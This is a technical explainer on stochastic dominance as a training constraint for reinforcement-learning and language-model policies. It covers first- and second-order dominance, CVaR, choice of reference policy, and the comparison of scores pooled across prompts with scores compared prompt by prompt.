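# Requiring learned policies to stochastically dominate a reference policy

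## What it means for one policy to dominate another

Stochastic dominance ranks uncertain prospects by their whole distribution of results instead of their averages. One prospect dominates another if, for every level of success, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level. The idea comes from statistics and economics. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, people used it in various forms as early as 1932 but didn't begin to develop it systematically until 1969–1970.

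Stochastic dominance has a newer use in machine learning. An engineer training a system to make decisions usually has an older or simpler system to compare it with, and can require the new one to dominate the old one. This rules out a system that does better on average but has worse results at the low end. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used a comparison of this kind to train language models on human preferences. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used one to restrain harmful responses.

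### Policies and their scores

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the numerical reward each action earns, which is higher when things go better. The situation is called a state (a robot's position, say), and the policy gives the probability of each action in that state. The return is the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies dominance to returns.

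A language model is also a policy. Its situation is a prompt, its action is a response, and its reward is usually one score for the whole response. A cost is like a reward except that lower is better, and designers often use one to measure harm. The reference policy is the one the learned policy has to match or beat. For a language model, it is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example responses.

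Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary prompt, so the scores usually come from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) relates these picks to scores by setting the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model this way on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harm.

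The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to that prompt changes no prediction. A point on this scale measures how reliably annotators prefer one response, not how much better it is.

Training optimises a reward model's score, which is a proxy for the true reward that people care about. A policy that dominates another in proxy reward is guaranteed to dominate it in true reward only if the true reward never falls as the proxy rises. Training also commonly includes a KL penalty, a term that lowers the training objective as the policy's response probabilities diverge from the reference policy's.

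### First-order dominance

Draw a prompt at random, let the policy respond, and record the score. Over many draws this gives the policy's outcome distribution. Write X for the score under the learned policy and Y for the score under the reference policy, and let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and G(x) the probability that Y is at most x. The learned policy first-order dominates the reference policy if

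F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x.

The inequality can look backwards because a smaller F(x) is better. F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x, so the inequality means that, for every x, the learned policy is no more likely than the reference policy to produce an outcome that low.

First-order dominance can also be stated with quantiles. The p-quantile F⁻¹(p) is the smallest value x for which F(x) is at least p; roughly, a share p of outcomes falls below it. Dominance holds exactly when F⁻¹(p) ≥ G⁻¹(p) for every p between 0 and 1. For example, the learned policy's 10th percentile and median must be at least as high as the reference policy's. Both forms of the condition allow equality, so every policy dominates itself, and a learner that finds no improvement can always satisfy the requirement by copying the reference policy.

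When each policy has a handful of equally likely outcomes, dominance is easy to check by sorting both lists of outcomes and comparing them rank by rank. For example, the reference policy might score 2, 4, 6 or 8, each with probability one quarter.

| Policy | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Mean | First-order dominates the reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | Yes, trivially |
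| Candidate | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Repaired candidate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Modest policy | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.25 | Yes |

The candidate raises the mean by a full point and improves three of the four outcomes, but it does not dominate the reference policy because a quarter of its scores are 1 or below, and none of the reference policy's are. Raising its lowest score from 1 to 2 would fix this. The modest policy barely improves on the reference policy, yet it passes, even though its mean is much lower than the candidate's. A dominance requirement can therefore reject policies that are better on average than those it accepts.

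A utility function u records how much someone values each outcome, and it is non-decreasing if that person never values a higher score less than a lower one. Economists care about first-order dominance because it holds exactly when the learned policy gives at least as high an expected utility, E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)], for every non-decreasing u (provided the expectations exist).

*Stochastic Dominance*, a set of lecture notes from an MIT microeconomics course, proves one half by constructing a person who prefers the reference policy when dominance fails. In that case, F(x*) > G(x*) at some threshold x*. The person cares only about clearing that threshold, with utility 1 above x* and 0 otherwise. Their expected utility is 1 − F(x*) under the learned policy, which is less than 1 − G(x*) under the reference policy. In the table, the threshold is 1, and the candidate clears it 75% of the time, compared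 with 100% for the reference policy.

For the other half, we draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and take both quantiles at that point, F⁻¹(U) and G⁻¹(U). The first has the learned policy's distribution and the second has the reference policy's. Under dominance, the first is at least as large as the second on every draw. Applying any non-decreasing utility preserves this order, so the learned policy's expected utility is at least as high as the reference policy's.

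So one policy dominates another when everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones would agree that it is at least as good, however cautious or reckless they are. Changing the scores in a way that keeps their order, such as stretching the top of the scale or squashing the bottom, doesn't affect dominance. This is useful when the scores come from a reward model and the gaps between them have no obvious meaning.

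Unanimity is hard to get. Someone who cares only about averages picks the candidate over the reference policy, but someone who cannot tolerate a score below 2 picks the reference policy, so neither policy dominates the other. First-order dominance is only a partial order, meaning it leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Cen and colleagues point out that for this reason there may be no policy that dominates all the others, but under mild conditions there is a policy that no other dominates.

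Exact dominance can also fail for reasons that don't matter in practice. Suppose the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned policy's scores are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.1. The learned policy does not dominate, even though it looks better in every way anyone could observe, because its slightly wider distribution makes it more likely to score below any threshold lower than −100.

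Chittepu and colleagues therefore use the size of the quantile gaps in training. For rewards, the shortfall is the integral over p of max(G⁻¹(p) − F⁻¹(p), 0), which is zero when dominance holds. The candidate in the table has a shortfall of a quarter of a point because it is one point below the reference over a quarter of its outcomes. The bell curve's shortfall is too small to measure.

### Second-order dominance, CVaR and costs

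Second-order dominance leaves fewer pairs of policies unranked than first-order dominance because it leaves out the preferences of people who like risk. It requires E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] only for utility functions that are non-decreasing and concave, meaning that each further point adds no more value than the one before. People with such utilities like more and dislike risk. Any policy that dominates in the first order also dominates in the second.

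A steady policy that scores 3, 4, 5 or 8 has a mean of 5, the same as the reference policy's, but fails the first-order test because its third outcome is 5 where the reference policy has 6. Someone who needs a score of 6 would prefer the reference policy. Nobody who dislikes risk would, because the reference policy is the steady policy plus noise. We can construct the reference policy by replacing each 3 with a gamble that gives 2 three times in four and 6 otherwise, and each 5 with a gamble that gives 6 three times in four and 2 otherwise. Neither gamble changes the average, and the outcomes become 2, 4, 6 and 8. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. *Stochastic Dominance* proves that nobody who dislikes risk gains from such noise, and states without a full proof that second-order dominance between policies with equal means always has this form.

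To test the condition without listing utility functions, compare the average shortfall below a target: E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every target t. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, derive an equivalent test from quantiles. Add up the quantiles from the bottom, and the learned policy's running total must never be behind:

∫₀ᵖ F⁻¹(s) ds ≥ ∫₀ᵖ G⁻¹(s) ds for every p.

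Dividing by p turns each side into an average over the worst share p of cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Second-order dominance means that the dominating policy's CVaR is at least as good as the other's for every p. The steady policy averages 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 over the worst quarter, half, three quarters and all of its cases, while the reference policy averages 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Second-order dominance, the weaker condition, depends on the spacing of the scores. If every 6 becomes a 7 and every 8 becomes a 9, the responses stay in the same order, but the steady policy now averages 4 over its worst three quarters and the reference policy about 4.33, so the steady policy no longer dominates the reference policy. A designer who applies this condition to reward-model scores is therefore relying on the gaps between them as well as their order.

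For costs, all of this is reversed, and the bad tail is the upper one. In the table below, X and Y are scores in the middle column and costs in the right column, and each condition must hold at every x, p or t.

| Condition on the learned policy | Rewards (higher is better) | Costs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First order, by distribution function | F(x) ≤ G(x) | F(x) ≥ G(x) |
| First order, by quantile | F⁻¹(p) ≥ G⁻¹(p) | F⁻¹(p) ≤ G⁻¹(p) |
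| Second order, by distance past a threshold | E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] | E[max(X − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)] |
| Second order, by CVaR | Average of the lowest share p is no lower | Average of the highest share p is no higher |

The second-order comparison for costs has a life of its own in insurance, where X is a loss and E[max(X − t, 0)] is the fair price of a contract that covers everything above t. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, gives its names there, the stop-loss order or increasing convex order, and writes the CVaR of a loss at level u as

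(1/(1 − u)) ∫ᵤ¹ F⁻¹(s) ds.

At u = 0.9, this is the average cost of the costliest tenth of outcomes. Many finance papers call it expected shortfall. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) notes that no event with probability 1 − u has a higher average cost than this quantity.

"Dominates" can mislead readers of this literature because it often keeps its mathematical sense of "tends to be larger" even when larger is worse. In Chittepu and colleagues' notation, for example, the reference policy's cost distribution dominates the learned policy's when the learned policy is safer.

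### Pairing the outcomes

The proof that used the same random number U for both quantiles relied on a coupling, which is a way of pairing the outcomes of two distributions without changing either distribution. Any two policies have many couplings, such as pairing their outcomes at random or pairing the worst outcomes of one with the best of the other. Roch (2023), in *Coupling*, proves that first-order dominance holds exactly when there is a coupling in which the learned policy's outcome is never lower than the reference policy's.

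If such a coupling exists, then whenever the reference policy's outcome exceeds some threshold, the learned policy's paired outcome does too, so the learned policy exceeds the threshold at least as often. Conversely, if dominance holds, pairing equal quantiles produces the coupling. For two samples of the same size, this means sorting both and pairing the i-th smallest score in one with the i-th smallest in the other, as Melnyk and colleagues do in training. In the worked example, the repaired candidate's 2, 5, 8 and 10 are paired with the reference policy's 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the candidate's score is at least as high in every pair.

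Strassen's theorem is more general and covers outcomes that are only partly ordered, such as a helpfulness score together with a safety score. In the version given in *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025), the two policies' outcomes can be paired so that the learned policy's outcome is always at least as good as the reference policy's exactly when the learned policy is at least as likely as the reference policy to land in every set of outcomes that is closed under improvement. A set is closed under improvement if any outcome better than one of its members is also in the set.

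A dominating policy can still make some users worse off, because the pairs come from the ranking and need not match real cases. Suppose the four outcomes belong to four people, and the reference policy scores 2 for Ana, 4 for Ben, 6 for Carla and 8 for Dev. The repaired candidate could score 10 for Ana, 8 for Ben, 5 for Carla and 2 for Dev. Its distribution is still 2, 5, 8 and 10, so it still dominates, even though Carla loses one point and Dev loses six.

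### Why ask for it

A policy can lower its mean cost while causing disasters more often. Suppose that in every thousand conversations, the reference policy causes a mild annoyance with a cost of 2 in 999 and a disaster with a cost of 1,000 in the other. Its mean cost is about 3. A new policy removes the annoyance but causes the disaster twice per thousand conversations, so its mean cost is 2. A rule that caps the mean at 2.5 would reject the reference policy and approve the new one. Safe RLHF, the earlier method that Chittepu and colleagues set out to improve on, uses this kind of rule when it maximises a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on expected cost. A dominance requirement would reject the new policy because it doubles the chance of a cost of 1,000.

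A cap on CVaR would also catch this case, because the average over the costliest 1% of conversations rises from 101.8 to 200. But over the costliest 90%, the new policy has the lower average, so someone has to choose the percentage and decide how much average performance to give up for a better tail. Cen and colleagues describe such choices as usually ad hoc. A careless choice can favor the worse policy. Suppose a designer scores policies by their mean minus half their variance. A policy that always earns 1 scores 1. Another that earns 1 half the time and 9 the other half has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so it scores −3 and loses, although it never earns less than the first. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński describe this as a general fault of popular dispersion measures, since using them can lead to choosing a policy that another available policy dominates.

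Requiring dominance means the designer does not have to choose a single attitude to risk, which is useful when the people affected by the policy have different attitudes or when nobody knows what their attitudes are. A first-order guarantee also covers every measure formed by putting non-negative weights on the quantiles, including the mean and CVaR at every level. The drawback is that the requirement rejects a policy that helps in almost every case but makes the rarest failures slightly more frequent. Establishing from limited data that a policy meets the requirement is a separate problem. It belongs to safe policy improvement, which studies how to learn a policy that is, with high confidence, no worse than the reference policy.

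The protection is also only relative to the reference policy. If that policy causes a disaster in one conversation out of a thousand, a policy that dominates it may cause disasters just as often.

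## Choosing the reference policy

Dominance protects only relative to the reference policy, so the protection it gives depends heavily on which policy the designer picks. That choice also determines how much room the requirement leaves for improvement.

### The candidates

When a hospital or an investment firm learns a new policy from its own records, the policy that produced the data is usually still in use. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from this case. The manager wants to know whether the new policy will do worse than the current one, and the records contain more about the current policy than about any alternative. Where the records contain too little data to support a change, the learner can keep following the current policy. Earlier methods adopted either the new policy or the current one in full. Petrik and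 colleagues combine the two state by state. They change the action where the gain is large or their model of the environment is accurate, and keep the current policy elsewhere. Their guarantee covers only the expected return.

The policy that produced the data can also differ from the deployed policy. When a hospital learns a policy from another hospital's records, the easiest guarantee to get is relative to the other hospital's policy, but the learned policy would replace the one the hospital now uses for its own patients. The deployed policy is then the better reference, even though the data may contain little about it.

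The usual reference for language models is the supervised fine-tuned model, which is convenient because engineers can draw as many responses from it as they like and already need it for the KL penalty. But they train further because that model isn't good enough. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They warn that penalising departures from the fine-tuned model can limit performance. They also tried two more capable models as the reference, which helped only if the reference was similar to the model in training, probably in architecture or pretraining data. DPO uses the probabilities that the reference assigns to particular responses, but a dominance comparison needs only scores for the reference's own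 responses, so the reference can be a much larger model, a set of rules or a person.

Human demonstrators are an attractive reference when people already accept how the demonstrators do the job. Designers can use them even when nobody has written down a reward, as *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) does by comparing several measures of performance at once. But *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) notes that outperforming every demonstration by a margin is often infeasible, so methods of this kind minimise the shortfall instead. For example, one driver may be the fastest and another may brake the most gently, and perhaps no policy can be both faster than the first and gentler than the second. Dominance over the demonstrators' outcome distribution on a single score is a weaker requirement, because the learned policy's worst results only have to at least match the demonstrators' worst,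 and its best results their best.

A deliberately cautious policy can be hard to dominate on one score and easy to dominate on another. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request, and each refusal has a harm score of 0. A policy that dominates it on harm can never score above 0, which may leave little besides refusing. Almost any policy dominates it in helpfulness. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy differently. The method calibrates on data from the cautious policy to decide how aggressively an untested policy may act, and it enforces a risk tolerance that the user declares. The user can therefore accept somewhat more risk than the cautious policy takes.

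The learner's own previous version can also serve as the reference, which then moves as training goes on.

### Weak references and strong ones

Dominating a weak reference guarantees little. The cost model that Chittepu and colleagues trained rated only 55% of their fine-tuned reference's responses as safe. A policy that dominates this reference in cost has to be safe at least as often, but up to 45% of its responses can still be unsafe.

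Requiring a margin of improvement over the reference does not guarantee fewer unsafe responses. Chittepu and colleagues set a target of 10 points for the total improvement across quantiles. Suppose that 55% of the reference's responses have a cost of −20, the other 45% have a cost of 20, and anything above 0 is unsafe. A policy that lowers the cost of the safe responses to −40 and leaves the others unchanged dominates the reference and improves on it by 11 points, but 45% of its responses are still unsafe. A designer who needs an unsafe share below 5% has to require that directly or find a reference that achieves it.

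A strong reference can leave no room for change. If it has the highest mean reward of any available policy, a dominating policy must have the same mean. The difference in means is the area between the two distribution functions, and under dominance the learned policy's function never rises above the reference's, so equal means force the two to coincide. Only policies with the same outcome distribution as the reference then satisfy the requirement. The same happens if the reference is the best available policy for any one strictly increasing utility function.

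A poorly designed statistical test can reject even an exact copy of the reference policy. Petrik and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's return with an optimistic estimate of the reference's. If the reference's return is estimated at 5, give or take 1, the test compares 4 for the copy with 6 for the reference, and the copy fails. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies in the same possible environment and take the worst difference over all environments that fit the data, which is always zero for an exact copy.

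### The lucky tail

A reference that usually performs poorly but occasionally earns a high return can rule out a much better policy. Suppose the reference earns 100 with probability 1% and 9 otherwise, for a mean of 9.91. A policy that always earns 99 fails first-order dominance because it never reaches 100. Only someone with extreme preferences would choose the reference, since they would have to value the gain from 99 to 100 more than 99 times as much as the gain from 9 to 99.

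The policy satisfies second-order dominance. If we average the worst cases under each policy, this one gets 99 whatever share of cases we include, while the reference gets 9 for shares up to 99% and 9.91 for all cases. So nobody who dislikes risk would prefer the reference.

Another way to admit the learned policy is to tolerate small violations. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) credits this idea to Leshno and Levy (2002), and *Almost Dominance* (2023) gives the first-order version. The area between F and G where the learned policy is worse, divided by the total area between them, must be at most ε, a tolerance below one half. In the example, the learned policy is worse only between 99 and 100, where F is 1 and G is 0.99, so that area is 0.01. It is better between 9 and 99, where the area is 89.1. The ratio is about 0.000112.

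The tolerance ε also determines whose preferences a policy must satisfy. A policy passes exactly when it satisfies everyone whose most valued point is worth at most (1 − ε)/ε times their least valued one, which is 99 times at a tolerance of 1%. But the numbers depend on the version of the test. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version that squares the quantile gaps, under which the same policy's ratio is about 1.2 in a million.

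Tolerances of this kind don't account for where the violation happens. For example, a policy that earns 101 but has a 0.1% chance of −100 has a violation ratio, measured by area, of about 0.12%, so a 1% tolerance admits it too.

| Comparison with the lucky reference | Always earns 99 | Earns 101, with a 0.1% chance of −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | Passes | Passes |
| First-order dominance | Fails | Fails |
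| Almost first-order dominance, 1% tolerance | Passes | Passes |
| First-order condition at thresholds below 99 only | Passes | Fails |
| Second-order dominance | Passes | Fails |

The last two rows are the useful ones for a designer who worries about disasters. Checking only thresholds below 99 keeps the comparison independent of how the scores are spaced, but someone has to choose the cutoff. Second-order dominance needs no cutoff, but it depends on the spacing.

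Noise can also make the objection disappear. According to *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), for any finite set of gambles there is some independent background risk that, when added to each gamble, makes those with higher means first-order dominate those with lower means. With the right noise in the scores, both the policy that always earns 99 and the one with the rare disaster would dominate the lucky reference. Dominance between noisy scores is therefore weaker evidence than dominance between the outcomes themselves.

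### References that move

Training often runs in rounds, with each round's policy serving as the next round's reference. Dominance is transitive, so if the dominance constraint holds exactly in every round, each new policy dominates all earlier ones, including the original reference.

Cen and colleagues, whose algorithm moves the reference to each policy it accepts, argue that a fixed reference gives up too much. If a designer maximises the mean among all policies that dominate a fixed reference, two of them can tie even though one dominates the other. The earlier steady policy, which scores 3, 4, 5 or 8, and the one that scores 2, 4, 6 or 8 both dominate a policy that always scores 2, and both have a mean of 5. Only a further comparison between them reveals that the steady one is better for people who dislike risk. (In the first-order case such ties cannot arise, because equal means force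 equal distributions.)

Tolerances also add up along the chain. Suppose each round may raise the chance of falling below any threshold by one percentage point. After ten rounds, a disaster rate of 2% could reach 12% without any comparison failing. Quantile shortfalls accumulate in the same way. The ratio ε does not, because anyone in the group it protects who accepts every step also accepts the whole sequence. But the damage at the bottom can still grow as long as the gains elsewhere grow with it.

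Some methods guarantee improvement over the previous policy only on average. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) limit each update by requiring an action's new probability divided by its old one to lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action taken 10% of the time can move to anywhere between 8% and 12%. For finite sets of states and actions, they prove that repeatedly choosing the best policy within this range never lowers the expected return and eventually reaches the optimum. The theorem doesn't cover the tail of the return distribution, which could get worse at every step.

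Transitivity also requires the same reward model in every round. Suppose policies A, B and C each always give their own fixed response. The first reward model scores A at 2, B at 3 and C at 1. After retraining, it scores A at 3, B at 1 and C at 2. Round one replaces A with B under the first model, and round two replaces B with C under the retrained one. Both replacements meet the dominance requirement, yet both models score C below A.

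In DPO, changing the reference changes a policy's scores even without retraining. The score of a response is its implicit reward, β log(p/p_ref), where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the learner and the reference assign to the response and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Each new reference starts with a score of zero on every response. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences have distorted one round's policy, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective, and later rounds may amplify it. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes moving the reference during DPO training by either copying the learner's parameters into it at set intervals or blending in a fraction of them. A network with blended parameters is a third policy, so dominating it does not imply dominating either of the two policies that were blended.

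Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a new reward model and training a policy against it, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it overfitted to its reward model again in the second round and never recovered, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Each round's starting policy was also the reference for the KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a moving reference from that of a bad starting point.

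Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend the opposite, resetting the reference to the latest policy, but for a problem where the reward is correct and fixed. A KL penalty towards the original model must be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty lets the policy almost stop producing the best responses while its average reward is still rising. They construct a case where the original model needs at most six tries on average to produce an optimal response, yet a standard training method takes exponentially many steps to get close to the optimum. Resetting the reference allows the penalty to be strong, and the policy can then reach the optimum through a series of small steps.

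A moving reference can make a given reward easier to optimise, but it gives little protection if the reward is wrong. Designers can anchor the KL penalty to a recent version of the policy and still check whether the learned policy dominates the original, rescoring both with the newest reward model each time.

### A reference known only from data

Sometimes a designer has records of what the reference did but not the policy itself. Medical records, for example, contain the doctors' decisions without the rule behind them. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) use methods that copy the reference wherever data are scarce, so they first estimate the reference by counting how often each action was recorded in each state.

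Suppose a method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learned policy's expected return is at most ζ below that of a known reference. With the estimated reference, the allowed loss relative to the true one grows to

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) √((3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N)),

and the probability falls to 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, γ is the discount factor, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of recorded runs, and δ′ is a failure probability that the designer chooses for the estimate. With 50 states, 4 actions, 1,000 runs and δ′ = 5%, the added loss is 55% of the whole range of possible returns. Getting it down to 5% takes about 122,000 runs. Longer runs are no substitute, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

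No setting of the algorithm removes this term. Simão and colleagues point out that if one did, somebody could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

Their experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. In a simulated helicopter task, they trained policies on 1,000 separate datasets of 3,000 recorded steps each. When given the true reference policy, their best method beat the reference policy's average return on 99% of the datasets. With two estimates of the reference, it did so on 76% and 78.5%. With 10,000 steps per dataset, the figures were 100%, 99.6% and 98%, in the same order.

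Estimating the reference policy lowered returns mostly on unlucky datasets. With 3,000 steps, the policies trained with either estimate still had a higher average return than the reference's 2.27. But at the 1st percentile across datasets, their returns were 1.71 and 1.51, compared with 2.31 when the method had the true reference. These percentiles reflect luck in data collection rather than the spread of outcomes under a single policy, which is what a dominance requirement concerns.

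Estimating the reference policy loosens the dominance requirement at every threshold. If the estimated distribution function is within τ of the true one everywhere, a policy that dominates the estimate is guaranteed only to satisfy F(x) ≤ G(x) + τ. One percentage point of slack hardly matters near the median, but it can double a 1% disaster rate. If the records include outcomes as well as actions, the designer can compare against those outcomes directly and needs the estimated policy only to copy the reference.

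### Several references at once

Training can also use more than one reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the case where the objective is the reward minus a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₁^α₁ × π₂^α₂ × … × exp(γr),

where πᵢ is the probability that reference i gives the response, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, r is the reward, and γ (here not a discount factor) is larger when the penalties are weaker. The references enter through a weighted geometric mean, so a response that one of them almost never gives becomes unlikely unless its reward is high.

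This does not guarantee dominance over each reference. Suppose there are two possible responses, and one reference gives the better response 90% of the time while the other reference gives it 50% of the time. With equal weights and very strong penalties, the optimal policy gives the better response about 75% of the time, so it dominates the second reference but not the first. Weaker penalties can raise this above 90%, but the objective does not require it.

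Requiring the learned policy to dominate every reference means it must match the best of them at each quantile. If one reference scores 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability and another always scores 5, the learned policy's four sorted outcomes must be at least 5, 5, 6 and 8. Neither reference meets that standard, and perhaps no available policy does, so the designer can't rely on copying a reference as a fallback. Requiring dominance over a random mixture of the references instead restores a fallback, because copying the mixture always meets the requirement. However, the learned policy is then guaranteed to dominate only the mixture, and may not dominate its strongest member.

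## Comparing across all prompts or within each one

A designer must choose between requiring pooled dominance and conditional dominance over the reference policy. Pooled dominance combines each policy's scores over all prompts into one distribution and compares the two distributions. Conditional dominance compares the policies at each prompt and requires the learned policy to dominate at every one. Melnyk and colleagues pool log-probability ratios across prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues pool costs.

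### Conditional dominance is stronger

Let w(x) be the share of prompt x in the traffic. Let F(t|x) be the probability that the learned policy scores at most t on that prompt, and G(t|x) the same probability for the reference policy. Conditional dominance means

F(t|x) ≤ G(t|x) for every t and every x.

The pooled distribution functions are weighted averages, F(t) = Σ w(x)F(t|x) and G(t) = Σ w(x)G(t|x). Pooled dominance requires only that F(t) ≤ G(t) for every t. Conditional dominance implies pooled dominance, because multiplying each inequality F(t|x) ≤ G(t|x) by w(x) and summing over x gives F(t) ≤ G(t).

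The converse fails. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and each policy always gives the same response to each.

| Prompt | Reference | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The reference's sorted scores are 0 and 1, and the new policy's are 0.1 and 1.1. The new policy is ahead by 0.1 at both ranks, so it dominates when scores are pooled across prompts, even though it scores 0.9 lower than the reference on the second prompt.

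The proof uses the same weights for both policies, which is reasonable for single prompts because users write them before the policy responds. In a long conversation or a control task, the policy's actions affect which states come next. Suppose the reference earns 10 in easy states and 0 in hard ones, and spends 10% of its time in hard states. A new policy earns 11 and 1, but spends half its time in hard states. The new policy earns more in every state, but its chance of earning 1 or less is 50%, compared with the reference's 10%. A designer can avoid this by conditioning on the starting state, which neither policy controls, and comparing returns over whole runs.

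### Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero

The example assumes that a score of 1 means the same on both prompts, which comparison data cannot establish. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function c of the prompt. The reward's zero level is therefore arbitrary at each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

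If we now add 10 to every score on the second prompt, the reference scores 0 and 11, and the new policy scores 1.1 and 10.1. The fit is as good as before, but the new policy no longer dominates when pooled, because its better score is below the reference's better score. The conditional comparison doesn't change, since the new policy still gains 1.1 on the first prompt and loses 0.9 on the second. The difference in means also stays at 0.1. The added constants therefore affect comparisons of pooled quantiles but not comparisons of averages.

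If the constants are far enough apart, the score ranges of different prompts stop overlapping. At a threshold t inside the range of prompt x, the prompts with lower ranges add their full weight to both F and G, and those with higher ranges add nothing. This leaves

F(t) − G(t) = w(x)[F(t|x) − G(t|x)],

so pooled dominance now requires dominance at x. For a finite set of prompts with bounded scores, then, a policy dominates when pooled under every choice of constants exactly when it dominates at every prompt.

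Engineers have little reason to notice this problem in ordinary training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so adding c(x) multiplies every term for the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, removes the constant more directly by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. A reward model can therefore train a good policy even if its constants differ greatly between prompts.

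DPO's implicit reward, β log(p/p_ref), leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, which amounts to choosing a particular constant for each prompt. If all responses to one prompt are equally good and all responses to another are equally bad, the optimal policy matches the reference on both prompts, and every implicit reward is 0. Pooling the scores across prompts therefore treats the good and bad responses as equal.

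In practice the constants are large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts instead of between responses to the same prompt. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models on the HelpSteer2 validation set, and about zero for human ratings of the same responses.

However, the constants partly reflect which prompts have better responses, even though pairwise training does not require reward models to learn this. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do differ between prompts, the models' average scores per prompt correlated with the average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the constants by subtracting each prompt's mean score, computed on a separate set of responses. Selecting the top-scoring 30% of all responses after this correction gave an average rating 0.07 to 0.33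 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than selecting without it. The constants therefore help with choosing training data, but a correlation of about 0.5 is weak support for a claim about every quantile of a pooled distribution.

### Anchoring the scores

To make scores comparable across prompts, a designer can collect judgements about single responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this for its cost model. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and also label each one safe or unsafe. When y₁ is the more harmful response, the training loss, as written out in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), is

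−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(x, y₂)),

where c is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms are equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one that has a cost of 0 and lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Adding 10 to a prompt's costs now has a price. A safe response with a cost of −2 has an 88% predicted chance of its correct label, and at a cost of 8 that chance is 0.03%.

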